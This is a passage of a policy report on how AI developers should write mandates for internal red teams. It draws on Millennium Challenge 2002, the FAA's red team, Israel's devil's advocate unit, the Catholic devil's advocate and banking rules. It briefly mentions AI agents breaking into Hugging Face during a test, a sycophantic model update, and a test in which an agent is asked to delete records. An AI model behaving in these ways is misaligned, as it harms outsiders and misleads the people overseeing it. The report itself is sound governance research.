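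Universities and campaign groups with different politics could also run such tests, if developers allow it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, and that companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service or by suspending the accounts of people who reported flaws. The study behind it, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposes that developers commit to protecting good-faith testers. Developers can do this without an act of Congress. A developer that refuses to test for political bias on the grounds that outsiders do it better should at least not ban them from doing so.

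### The general case for narrow mandates

Some people defend narrow mandates without pointing to any harm from a particular test. Their arguments, each partly right, are that a narrow mandate gives testers focus, makes results comparable, keeps product teams cooperative and prevents testers from pursuing their own politics.

A team that tries to examine everything in six weeks may not examine anything properly. Open instructions don't guarantee breadth either, since testers in the exercises that *STAR* compared tended to gather around a few themes. These are good reasons to assign topics and hours, but not to favour safe topics over awkward ones, because a team can focus just as well on the risk that most worries it. Simulations by Feffer, Qian and colleagues also showed that narrowing a team's focus doesn't reliably make attacks more effective.

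If testers change the questions every time, nobody can tell whether a new model is safer than the old one. A company can keep a fixed set of tests for this comparison and reserve part of the team's time, perhaps a fifth, for anything the testers think the fixed set misses. It should report the two sets of results separately, because a model could improve on the fixed tests while an untested risk grew.

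The argument about cooperation is harder to answer. A product team knows where its system is weak, and it may stop telling the red team if the red team can block a launch. The detection rate would then fall in every category, including the uncontroversial ones. In the earlier example with two especially risky sensitive categories, the full review would be as weak as the restricted one only if its detection rate fell from 80% to about 40%. If all ten categories were equally risky, a fall to about 64% would be enough. A manager who makes this argument should have some evidence of how much help the testers would lose.

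Executives can also keep product teams cooperative without excluding topics from review. They can make red-team access to the system a condition of release and give the product team time to repair a flaw before the report goes to the board. They can let the product team add comments to the report, but should not let it edit the findings. Some product managers will still share less with the red team than they would with a friendly colleague.

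Testers have political views, and a team free to choose every topic could spend its time collecting evidence for a cause. But the managers who draw up exclusions also have political views, and usually more power. A useful safeguard is to make testers write down, before they begin, who the suspected failure would hurt and which result would count against their suspicion. Someone who disagrees with them can then review the plan. The company can also let testers collect the data but forbid them to campaign with it.

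### A procedure for deciding

Anyone who proposes excluding a test should first say specifically who would be harmed by running it, and how. Calling the test "sensitive" or the risk "reputational" is not enough. Neither is a lawyer's worry that the company would then know about a harm it is already causing. If the test would hurt only people whom a true result would embarrass, it should stay in scope, and those people shouldn't make the decision.

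If the harm is real, the organisation should next check whether a different method, tester or audience would remove it. A sealed network can protect bystanders from a cyberattack test. A government scientist with security clearance can ask questions that a company's staff can't, and a small group with a need to know can read an answer that would be dangerous to publish. The organisation should exclude the topic only if none of these changes works, alone or in combination, and then only the part that causes the harm. It should record the decision in writing and set a date to review it.

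When a British developer tests whether its image generator will produce illegal images, the harm is that the test may create one. Showing the result to fewer people would not help, because making the image is itself an offence. The authorised-tester scheme would help, but it was not yet running in October 2026. Lawful substitutes would cover part of the risk, so the developer should exclude the deliberate generation of such images, test its filters and the model's related abilities, and apply for authorisation when ministers open the scheme.

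In one test, a fictional chief executive asks an agent to delete records before an inspection. The mailbox is simulated, the records are invented, and nobody has to look at anything distressing. The only real danger is to the testers' careers, and an external evaluator who reports to the board can run the test without that danger. The company therefore can't justify excluding the test because of its procedure.

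## How other institutions limited their official opponents

An organisation that appoints someone to oppose its plans can still control what that person attacks, who hears the results and whether anyone acts on them. The US armed forces, the US aviation regulator, Israeli military intelligence and the Catholic Church have each imposed such limits in a different way. Critics have blamed the limits for what happened later, and the evidence is much better in some cases than in others.

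### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, a war game that ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, involved more than 13,500 US service members and cost $250 million. US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran it on orders from Congress. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly with better information and precise attacks. In the scenario, set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 people played the US forces, and a Red team of 90 played a rogue general and his army in the Persian Gulf. Much of the fighting was simulated by computer, but real troops, ships and aircraft practised landings in the United States.

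General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, to lead Red. Van Riper already doubted the concepts under test and had reason to distrust the organisers. In a 2001 exercise, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where the missiles were. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that the command promised Van Riper an honest contest the following year, and that Kernan announced beforehand that Red had "the ability to win here".

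Van Riper could plan his own campaign, choose when to attack and hide his intentions even from the diplomat who played his country's leader. Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he attacked first. Red fired missiles from land, aircraft and merchant ships, and sent speedboats full of explosives at Blue's fleet. By Zenko's count, Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes.

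Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out landings that depended on the fleet, so Kernan told the controllers to refloat the virtual ships. Officially, Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or a landing ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF stands for joint task force).

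Van Riper set out his objections in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which he finished three days before the game ended. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) asked for it. Van Riper listed the limits on Red, the organisers' reasons for them and how seriously he thought each limit would affect the assessment. The table shows some of the main limits.

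| Limit on Red | Organisers' reason | Effect, in Van Riper's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks at night unless Blue acted first | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| No attacks on Blue forces during their move to the Gulf | Blue could not revise its plan of operations in time | Moderate |
| No attack on an aircraft bringing Blue forces | The computer that tracked the deployment could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
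| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the Red general; later, Blue's response would be too secret for the game | Significant |
| Exercise director's orders replace Van Riper's from 29 July | Live landings had to go ahead | Very significant |

Once Van Riper had lost control, the organisers increasingly scripted events. They ordered Red's air defence units to reveal their positions by switching on their radars and to "absorb expected BLUE strikes". When Blue's planners found that their forces were too weak to capture four islands, the controllers had Red's troops surrender on two of them. Blue also wanted to kill the Red general but could not find him, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

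Van Riper considered some of the flaws minor, such as the lack of independent reporters in the simulated news coverage. This selectiveness makes his report more credible, though he was a participant whose side had lost.

Kernan defended the organisers at a press briefing that September, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that an exercise lets troops practise established methods while an experiment tests new ideas, and he thought Van Riper had judged the experiment as an exercise. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, commanders could wait for chemical contamination to clear or land somewhere else, but the game's timetable and the available training areas allowed neither.

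Kernan also gave reasons to doubt Red's early victory. The real ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to the same positions, within easy reach of Red's missiles. The Navy would normally have stayed far out at sea. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because the software kept firing at civilian aircraft and shipping. Van Riper's naval expert corrected for a different software fault, which had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, and found that the correction would have saved only one ship. He did not correct for either problem Kernan described.

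The first strike is therefore weak evidence that a real fleet would have lost 19 ships, but better evidence that Blue's planning failed. Van Riper noted that Blue had reported in its 15 July intelligence summary that Red was practising how to make missiles from sea and air arrive almost simultaneously. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue.

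Kernan's explanation justifies restarting the game, since the command could not reasonably send thousands of troops home because the virtual fleet had sunk. It also justifies some of the later limits. A commander can learn whether his communications work during a landing even if the enemy has orders to lose, and Kernan reported that his communications worked. But such a landing cannot show that Blue's methods would defeat an enemy who was trying to win.

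At the briefing, Kernan denied that the organisers had preconceived anything. U.S. Joint Forces Command's final report, which became public only in 2010, contradicts him. Zenko quotes the command's admission in the report that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Yet in the introduction, the command called the game "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date" without explaining how Blue had won.

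The limits clearly caused the final result, but their effect on military policy is harder to establish. According to Zenko, senior officials claimed that the game had validated all 11 major concepts. But at his briefing, Kernan recommended only two of the four main concepts for further adoption and said that the other two, including the use of political and economic pressure alongside force, were not ready. Van Riper had also found little evidence that those two worked. The command noticed some of the weaknesses despite the scripted victory, and nobody can know what it would have concluded if Van Riper had stayed in control.

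The game also led some participants to take red teams more seriously. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who led Blue, later estimated that he had set up at least 20. But War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, which a member of Van Riper's team helped to write, argues that the command's credibility never recovered.

### The aviation regulator's red team

Van Riper's opponents changed the test while it was under way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly let its red team run its tests but then failed to use the results.

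The FAA created its red team in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988. Between four and eight agents travelled to airports in the United States and abroad and tried to get weapons and imitation bombs past security. Airlines were then responsible for screening passengers and bags, usually through contractors, and local FAA offices also tested the screening. Local inspectors placed an imitation bomb in a nearly empty bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it. They did this because a failure could lead to a penalty and the FAA wanted to be fair to the airlines. The red team hid its devices among other objects, as a terrorist would.

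In 2002 Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the team, filed a formal disclosure with the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblowing by federal employees. He alleged that FAA managers had deliberately suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. The transport department's inspector general investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) sent the results to the president with its own assessment.

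The inspector general found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. One of the worst results came from Frankfurt in 1996, where the team planned to send 60 suitcases containing imitation bombs through X-ray screening. Screeners missed the first 13, and the FAA suspended the tests to give US airlines time to improve. When the team returned a few months later, screeners missed another 18, and the FAA ended the project.

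The FAA stopped early, but it would have learned little more about how bad the screening was from the full set of 60 tests. If screeners had been able to detect even one device in ten, they would have missed 31 in a row only about 4% of the time, assuming the tests were independent.

Managers had expected the Frankfurt tests to go badly. According to the inspector general, they had ordered them to persuade Congress to pay for better scanners. The subject was alarming and the airlines had much more to lose, but a failure was useful to those managers, which brings the tests close to this report's definition of uncontroversial.

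After the tests, the FAA's regional manager trained screeners with X-ray photographs of the bags they had missed, and met German officials to press for several layers of security. Nobody told the red team, so Dzakovic had good reason to think that the FAA had ignored the results, although in this case it had not.

Elsewhere, follow-up was poor. The red team's founding document, written by its manager Leo Boivin, did not specify how to choose airports or what the reports should contain. Managers did not consider retesting part of the team's job and left it to the local offices. Headquarters received the team's reports and sent warning letters to airlines, but it did not routinely share the letters with the local offices or track whether anyone had fixed the problems. The team's main limits were therefore that it could not check repairs or demand them.

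Dzakovic also alleged that managers had dropped whole types of test when failure rates were high. The inspector general reviewed the team's statistics and found that the team had continued every type of test despite poor results. Dzakovic said that Boivin had told him to leave an airline manager's damaging remark out of a report on San Juan airport in Puerto Rico. Boivin denied it, and the colleague who would have heard the remark could not recall it.

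Dzakovic's allegation about advance warnings was partly right. In August 1999 Boivin told agents to contact local FAA security managers before testing one kind of baggage scanner. He said that agents had wasted trips to scanners that were broken or had no trained operator, and that he had not given the exact date or time. The inspector general found this plausible and calculated that the failure rate rose slightly after the change. The rise does not prove the warnings were harmless. According to Dzakovic, most agents ignored the instruction, and the team switched to harder test objects during the same period, either of which could have hidden an effect.

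The inspector general concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but did not find that managers had deliberately suppressed the results. Elaine Kaplan, the Special Counsel, accepted these findings as reasonable and argued that the harm to aviation security was the same whatever the managers intended. She criticised the government for failing to identify the managers responsible. The new Transportation Security Administration had kept all former members of the red team out of its own covert tests, although the investigation had found no wrongdoing by them.

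Intent still matters for preventing a repeat. If managers are hiding results, the team needs a way to report without going through them. If managers are losing track of results, a list of unresolved findings with a named person responsible for each could solve much of the problem.

The inspector general thought better tracking would have made screening consistently better. The failures at Frankfurt give some reason to doubt this, because the airlines knew about the first 13 and had months to respond. The inspector general attributed the failures partly to machines that produced poor black-and-white images, while Dzakovic blamed inattentive operators.

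The FAA's failure is even harder to link to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for Congress and the president, believed that the hijackers had probably carried small knives that the rules then allowed on board. Screeners who followed the rules perfectly might have let those knives through. The red team's history is strong evidence that airport security was weak and that the FAA knew it, but not that acting on the findings would have prevented the attacks.

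### Israel's devil's advocate unit

The FAA's headquarters lost track of its testers' findings. Israeli military intelligence gave its official critic direct access to the country's leaders, who could ignore what they read.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack that Israeli intelligence analysts had thought unlikely. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended more independent assessments, among other changes. According to the magazine Al Majalla, military intelligence created a department in 1974 to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true."

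The unit's head could write to senior commanders and politicians. In *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, The Times of Israel relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 that he warned four times in the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Two of these warnings were letters he sent in late September to all the senior decision-makers in the army and government. He challenged the prevailing assessment and argued that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. The attack killed at least 1,195 people, and Hamas and its allies abducted another 251.

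The documented limits on the unit concern its resources and status, and no published order appears to have forbidden it to examine Hamas. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. In *7 October* (Bar, 2024), the Israeli analyst Shmuel Bar writes that military intelligence had cut the number of officers and lowered their commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by the time of the attack. A less senior commander may find it harder to get a meeting or persuade a general to reopen a settled question.

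These limits probably weakened the unit, but they do not explain why leaders rejected its warnings, because leaders also rejected warnings from people outside the unit. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a young non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings over six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, quotes an e-mail in which an intelligence sergeant warned that the "sword is coming". A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

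Senior officials believed that Hamas did not want a major war, and they interpreted new evidence to fit that belief. A larger unit under a general might have changed their minds, or it might have had no more effect. The public accounts also do not show how often the unit had predicted a confrontation that never came, so nobody can calculate how much attention its September warnings deserved at the time. The warnings, as reported, were also so general that even a leader who believed them would not have known to expect an invasion of Israeli towns.

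### The Catholic promoter of the faith

The original devil's advocate was the promoter of the faith, a Catholic Church lawyer who argued against candidates for sainthood. Under the old procedure, he examined the evidence and wrote down every reasonable objection to a candidate's virtues and claimed miracles, and the candidate's lawyers had to answer. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia* of 1907, no important act in the process was valid unless he was present. But he could oppose only candidates whom others had proposed, and the pope made the final decision.

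In January 1983, Pope John Paul II changed the role of the promoter of the faith, the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate". An official called a relator now supervises a historical study of each candidate for sainthood, which should include the unfavourable evidence. The promoter no longer has to argue against the candidate. He chairs a meeting of theologians, votes with them and writes a report on their discussion. The Church can still hear from opponents. At its invitation, the journalist Christopher Hitchens gave evidence against Mother Teresa, who became a saint in 2016.

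The many people who believe that this reform greatly increased the number of new saints often make a misleading comparison between the 482 people whom John Paul II canonised and the 98 canonisations by all earlier twentieth-century popes. The 98 cannot be a count of people, because two of those popes, Paul VI and Pius XII, canonised 117 people between them. The figure probably counts each group of martyrs as one canonisation. The next table counts individuals throughout, and its last column leaves out groups of more than 20 martyrs.

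| Pope | People canonised | Per year | Per year without large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pius XII (1939–1958) | 33 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Paul VI (1963–1978) | 84 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| John Paul II (1978–2005) | 482 | 18.2 | 4.4 |
| Benedict XVI (2005–2013) | 45 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Weakening the devil's advocate in 1983 can hardly explain how most of John Paul II's 482 saints reached the final stage of canonization. Martyrs from Korea, Vietnam and China account for 340 of them, and the Church had beatified nearly all of these martyrs before the reform, when the traditional advocate could still object. The reform also can hardly explain the case of the martyrs of Otranto in Italy, about 800 people whom Pope Francis canonized in a single ceremony in 2013, because the Church had beatified them in 1771.

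Even without the large groups, John Paul II canonised people about three times as fast as Paul VI. The timing also fits the reform, since he had canonised only four people in the four years before it. But the new rules changed much more than the advocate's job. They cut the usual number of miracles required at each stage from two to one. The old rules normally delayed the debate on a candidate's virtues until 50 years after death, but a diocese could now open a case after five years. Paul VI had already simplified the inquiry in 1969.

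John Paul II also wanted more saints, especially from countries that had few, and canonised the Korean martyrs in Seoul. In *Saints Marching In, 1590–2012*, the economists Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary found that the rate of canonisation depended strongly on how many beatified people were waiting. They also suggested that competition with Protestant churches had encouraged the Catholic Church to name more saints since about 1900.

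Every pope who changed the advocate's role also changed other things, so the effect of that change can't be isolated from the figures. A pope who wanted more saints had reason to weaken the opposition and to simplify the rest of the procedure. The count is also a poor measure of the advocate's value, because his job was to catch unworthy candidates and nobody has an independent list of those the Church should have rejected.

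### Experiments on assigned and genuine dissent

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time, which is rarely possible with historical cases. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published a comparison of three ways for a group to make a business decision. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members criticised a plan that others had proposed. In the "dialectical inquiry" groups, the critics also had to develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The remaining groups discussed the problem until they agreed.

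Both forms of organised opposition produced better recommendations and underlying assumptions than ordinary discussion, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the groups that sought agreement were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again. Organised criticism therefore reduced goodwill somewhat, even in a laboratory where nobody's career depended on the result.

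In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that decision-makers did better when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's plan than when they received the plan without criticism. This suggests that someone assigned to argue against a proposal can be useful.

Genuine disagreement may be even more useful than assigned opposition. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a person who really disagreed with a group with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Groups that faced the genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups that faced any of the role-players, even one who also held the assigned view. People seem to take an argument less seriously when they know someone was told to make it.

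Nemeth's results are consistent with Schwenk's because the two compared devil's advocacy with different things. An assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. Nemeth also measured how well a group thought during a discussion, not whether a powerful institution acted on a warning. The Israeli sergeant was entirely sincere, but that did not lead the institution he warned to act.

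These experiments suggest that testing is still worthwhile when testers may not choose their own target, since critics in the laboratory improved decisions without choosing what to criticise. They also suggest that if managers choose every target, the organisation loses the doubts its testers actually hold, and colleagues may dismiss the remaining objections as part of the testers' job. Van Riper was valuable partly because he really thought Blue's concepts were dangerous.

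Sincerity probably matters less when a tester can produce physical or technical evidence. The 31 suitcases in Frankfurt got through screening whether or not the agents believed it was poor. Sincerity matters more when the red team challenges a plan or a safety argument, because the result then depends on whether other people will reconsider. None of these experiments compared critics who could choose their target freely with critics who could not, so the size of the loss from restricting that choice remains unknown.

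## Writing a mandate for an internal red team

An AI developer can avoid gaps like those in the founding document of the FAA's red team by settling eight matters in writing before testing starts, in this order:

1. Put every system, topic and safety claim in scope.
2. List each exclusion with its reason, owner, expiry date and substitute tester.
3. Decide whether testers may challenge the safety argument and the release decision.
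4. Fix the testers' access and time.
5. Reserve a share of their hours for targets they choose.
6. Set a reporting line that bypasses the team under review.
7. Name who may pause or cancel a test.
8. Require every report to state its scope.

The most detailed precedent comes from banking. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms selected by supervisors must let a red team attack their live systems at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. An AI developer can use the same procedure but needs a different list of targets, because the DORA tests check whether intruders can get in, not whether a product is fit to sell.

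### Scope

A drafter can list what the team may test, or list only what it may not test. A list of permitted targets gives testers clear legal authority, which they need because an unauthorised attack on someone's computers is usually a crime. But it also excludes every risk the drafter didn't think of. Putting all topics and claims in scope by default is safer, with a list of permitted targets only for systems that belong to other companies.

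EU rules for banks require a firm to list all the functions it considers critical or important, such as processing payments, including those it does not plan to test. For each function left out of the test, the list must contain "the explanation of the reasons for which it is not included". The firm's board approves the document and sends it to the authority that oversees the test. Under DORA itself, the scope "shall be validated by the competent authorities".

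A firm can therefore still leave out a function, but it has to tell its board and its supervisor. It also has to choose which functions to test based on their importance. Under the regulation's preamble, importance includes a function's "symbolic or political status", so political prominence is a reason to test a function.

The inventory is the weak point because the firm draws it up. If the firm never identifies a function as important, it has no exclusion to explain. An AI developer's list of risks has the same weakness. The developer's safety framework is too narrow to be the only source for that list, since it covers only catastrophes. The drafter should add the harms in the company's usage policy, its past incidents and complaints, and the risks listed in outside rules. Testers should be able to add categories, and removing a category should count as an exclusion.

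### Exclusions

For each excluded test, the mandate should state the harm that running it would cause, following the procedure described earlier, and name who approved the exclusion. A board committee can reasonably approve each exclusion, since exclusions should be much rarer than tests. Asking the board to approve every test would be too slow (Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance partly for this reason).

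Each exclusion also needs a named owner who can explain it and has to propose ending it once the reason for it no longer applies. At Lehman Brothers, several people discussed adding property and private equity to the stress tests, but none of them had both the responsibility and the authority to add them.

If an exclusion has an expiry date, someone has to justify it again to keep it. If Lehman's exclusion had lapsed every year, the bank would have had to renew it in 2006 and 2007, while it was buying large amounts of the excluded assets. Many months can still pass between renewals, so an exclusion should also lapse when the excluded area changes substantially. For an AI developer, such a change could be giving a model access to a new tool or selling it to a new kind of customer.

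The last entry is the substitute tester, the person or organisation that will examine the risk instead. If there is none, the entry should be "nobody", so that the board knows the category is untested.

Under DORA, firms that use their own staff as testers "shall contract external testers every three tests", and the most significant banks may use only external testers. The relevant authority must approve internal testers and verify that they have enough resources and no conflicts of interest. The internal team must have a leader and at least two other members, all employed by the firm or its group for the past year. An outside company must supply the intelligence about likely attackers, so the firm's staff never choose the threats entirely by themselves.

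Lawmakers allowed internal testers so that firms could use the resources they already had, according to Recital 61 of the act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. Alternating internal and external testers is a sensible compromise for AI developers too, because staff know where a system is likely to be weak, while outsiders have less to lose from an unwelcome result. But outsiders should run every test of a subject that employees have good reason to avoid, since one external test in every three is too few.

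### What testers may conclude

The narrowest mandate allows testers only to describe failures. This keeps them to what they can demonstrate and means they don't have to weigh a product's benefits, which they may know little about. But a list of failures doesn't show whether the company's argument for release still holds. Suppose testers find that a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests. That finding matters much more if the company's argument assumed the filter would miss almost none, and someone has to be free to point that out.

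At the other extreme, testers could have a veto over releases. That would make them hard to ignore, but it would also lead to the loss of cooperation discussed earlier, and testers might hesitate to report an uncertain finding if it could stop a launch. It would be better to let testers challenge the safety argument and recommend a delay or cancellation, and to require the executive who decides on the release to answer them in writing before the release. The executive could still overrule them, but would have to give reasons that the board can read.

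US bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for review that can change a decision. The term became widely known through SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the financial models banks use to estimate prices and losses. Supervisors rescinded that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the term and defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who "evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes". These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

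A red team that may only list failures would not meet this standard, however skilled its members are. But the standard has little legal force. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

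### Access and time

Testers who can switch off the filters, read the model's reasoning and retrain a copy learn what the model could do if a safeguard failed or a thief stole it. Giving them only a customer's access is more realistic and shows what a customer could do, but they may spend all their time on the outer safeguards and learn nothing about what is behind them.

Under the EU rules for banks, testers start from outside, and if they get stuck, the firm's staff in charge of the exercise can give them information or access, such as an account on the internal network. The testers' report must list any such help, which the regulation calls a "leg-up". An AI red team could likewise start with a customer's account and, after a fixed number of days, get a version of the model without filters. Its report should then separate the failures that any customer could cause from those that needed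 help.

The mandate should also specify which methods testers may use. A bank's test plan has to list both permitted and forbidden techniques, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. Listing the forbidden techniques lets a reader check whether a serious failure could be found only by using one of them.

The regulation requires an active attack phase of "at least 12 weeks". AI evaluators often get much less time, and some outside reviewers have had less than a week before a release or no access at all. A developer that releases a model every few weeks can hardly delay each one for three months. Instead, the team can test successive versions during training and then check whether its findings still apply to the final one. But late changes can create new failures, as happened with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so the mandate should guarantee a minimum number of days with the version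 that customers will receive.

### Hours that testers control

If managers allocate all of the testers' time, the testers cannot follow up a suspicion that nobody else shares. The experiments on genuine dissent described earlier give some indirect support for letting testers choose part of their work.

Reserving a fifth of the team's time, as suggested earlier, is a reasonable start, but no experiment establishes the best share. A larger share would leave less time for the fixed tests, while a much smaller one might not be enough to build a single difficult test. The regulation for banks contains a weaker version of this idea. It requires a firm to run at least three attack scenarios and allows one of them to be a speculative threat that isn't based on current intelligence. But the manager of the exercise selects the scenarios and may leave out the speculative one.

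The drafter also has to decide whether testers may use these hours on an excluded topic. Allowing this would undermine exclusions that protect people from real harm, but forbidding it could let managers use exclusions to control how testers spend the hours. Testers should therefore respect the exclusion but be able to use the time to build a safer version of the test or gather evidence that the reason for the exclusion no longer holds.

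Managers under deadline pressure will be tempted to use the reserved hours for something else. If each report must list the hours spent on every category, it will be easy to notice when they do.

### Who receives the findings

A red team can report to the head of product, the executive responsible for safety, the chief executive or a board committee. The head of product can fix problems fastest but has the most to gain from a mild report. A board committee has less stake in the launch, but it meets rarely and may not understand the technical findings. Internal auditors in corporations usually report to both an executive and the board. The executive handles daily matters such as office space and computing, while the board receives the findings and approves the budget and the appointment or dismissal of the head of audit.

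In all but exceptional cases, the defenders in a bank's threat-led test do not know that the test is happening. Within four weeks of the attack phase, the testers report to the small group of staff who run the exercise. That group must pass the report to the defenders and the authority's test managers "without undue delay". The authority therefore sees the testers' report before the firm submits its own summary.

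The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) include a rule for restricted reviews. A scope limitation is anything that prevents auditors from doing the work they planned, such as a staff shortage or a refusal to give them data. The auditors must first try to resolve it with management. If that fails, the head of audit must take it to the board. A red team's mandate can copy this rule almost unchanged, but should add a deadline of perhaps five working days for resolving the limitation with management, so that management cannot prolong the negotiation until the launch.

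Under the Federal Reserve's new guidance, the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure", which is an argument against relying too much on reporting lines. Israel's devil's advocate unit could write directly to the country's leaders and still failed to persuade them. A separate reporting line is still worth having because it stops the people under review from rewriting the findings, but it cannot strengthen a weak test or make a board pay attention.

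### An internal audit function

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that the leading AI companies should have a separate group that checks their risk management and reports directly to the board. Banks would call this group the third line of defense, which examines whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

Such auditors would not need to attack models themselves, because they could compare the red team's mandate with its actual work, look for exclusions that had expired without anyone noticing, and check whether engineers had fixed the failures in earlier reports. The FAA badly needed someone to track fixes in this way. Schuett thinks an audit function could also find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

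Schuett acknowledges three objections. Audits slow down a company that is trying to move quickly, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last objection is especially serious for AI developers because few people know what an adequate test for a deceptive model looks like, whereas a bank auditor can compare the bank's procedures with decades of experience. Lehman's case adds another reason for doubt, since the bank was slow to act on its internal auditors' warning about unsellable assets.

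The proposal is still worth adopting in a large company, mainly because checking mandates and tracking repairs takes much less AI expertise than judging a model. A developer with 50 employees could instead pay an outside auditor for a few days each year. Neither arrangement replaces a red team, because auditors who review only the company's procedures won't discover a new jailbreak.

### Stopping a test and reporting what it covered

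Some tests need an emergency stop, as OpenAI learned when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Letting more people stop a test protects outsiders better but makes interference more likely. A mandate can address both concerns by setting different rules for pausing and cancelling. Anyone who sees a danger to people or systems outside the test should be able to pause it at once. Only someone with no stake in the result should be able to cancel the test, and a pause should end automatically unless that person extends it in writing.

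In a bank's threat-led test, the employee in charge may suspend the attack only in exceptional circumstances, where it could damage data or equipment or disrupt important services. The regulation does not list embarrassment to the bank as a reason to suspend. The testers and the authority also have to agree on when the attack phase ends, so the bank cannot end it early on its own.

The final step is to specify what every report must disclose. A bank's test summary must include the agreed scope and "the rationale behind the inclusion or exclusion" of its important functions. The authority's certificate for the test must identify any in-scope function the testers never reached. The internal auditors' standards also require a final report to explain any scope limitations. For an AI red team, the report should include the mandate, the exclusions, the versions and safeguards tested, the hours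 per category and every change to the plan. The red team should write this disclosure, and any shorter summary for executives should include the full list of exclusions.

The EU rules have been in force only since July 2025, and supervisors do not appear to have published how often they reject a bank's proposed scope. It is too early to know whether requiring banks to give reasons leads them to test more or only to write better explanations.

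### What AI rules decide from outside

AI developers are no longer entirely free to choose some of the items on their lists. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks that their own models might create.

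OpenAI signed the code a few months after it removed persuasion from its own framework. By signing, it committed to assess harmful manipulation, which partly fills that gap. An outside list can therefore keep a topic in scope after a company has dropped it. But the code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for the models the code covers since 2 August 2026.

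The code also limits how far a company can rely on its own staff for testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. They are exempt if the model is demonstrably about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have made reasonable efforts and found no evaluator. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The institute's second summary, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), describes the duty to draw out a model's abilities with methods as good as those a likely misuser would have. A mandate that allowed only typed prompts would probably not meet this duty if likely misusers could retrain the model.

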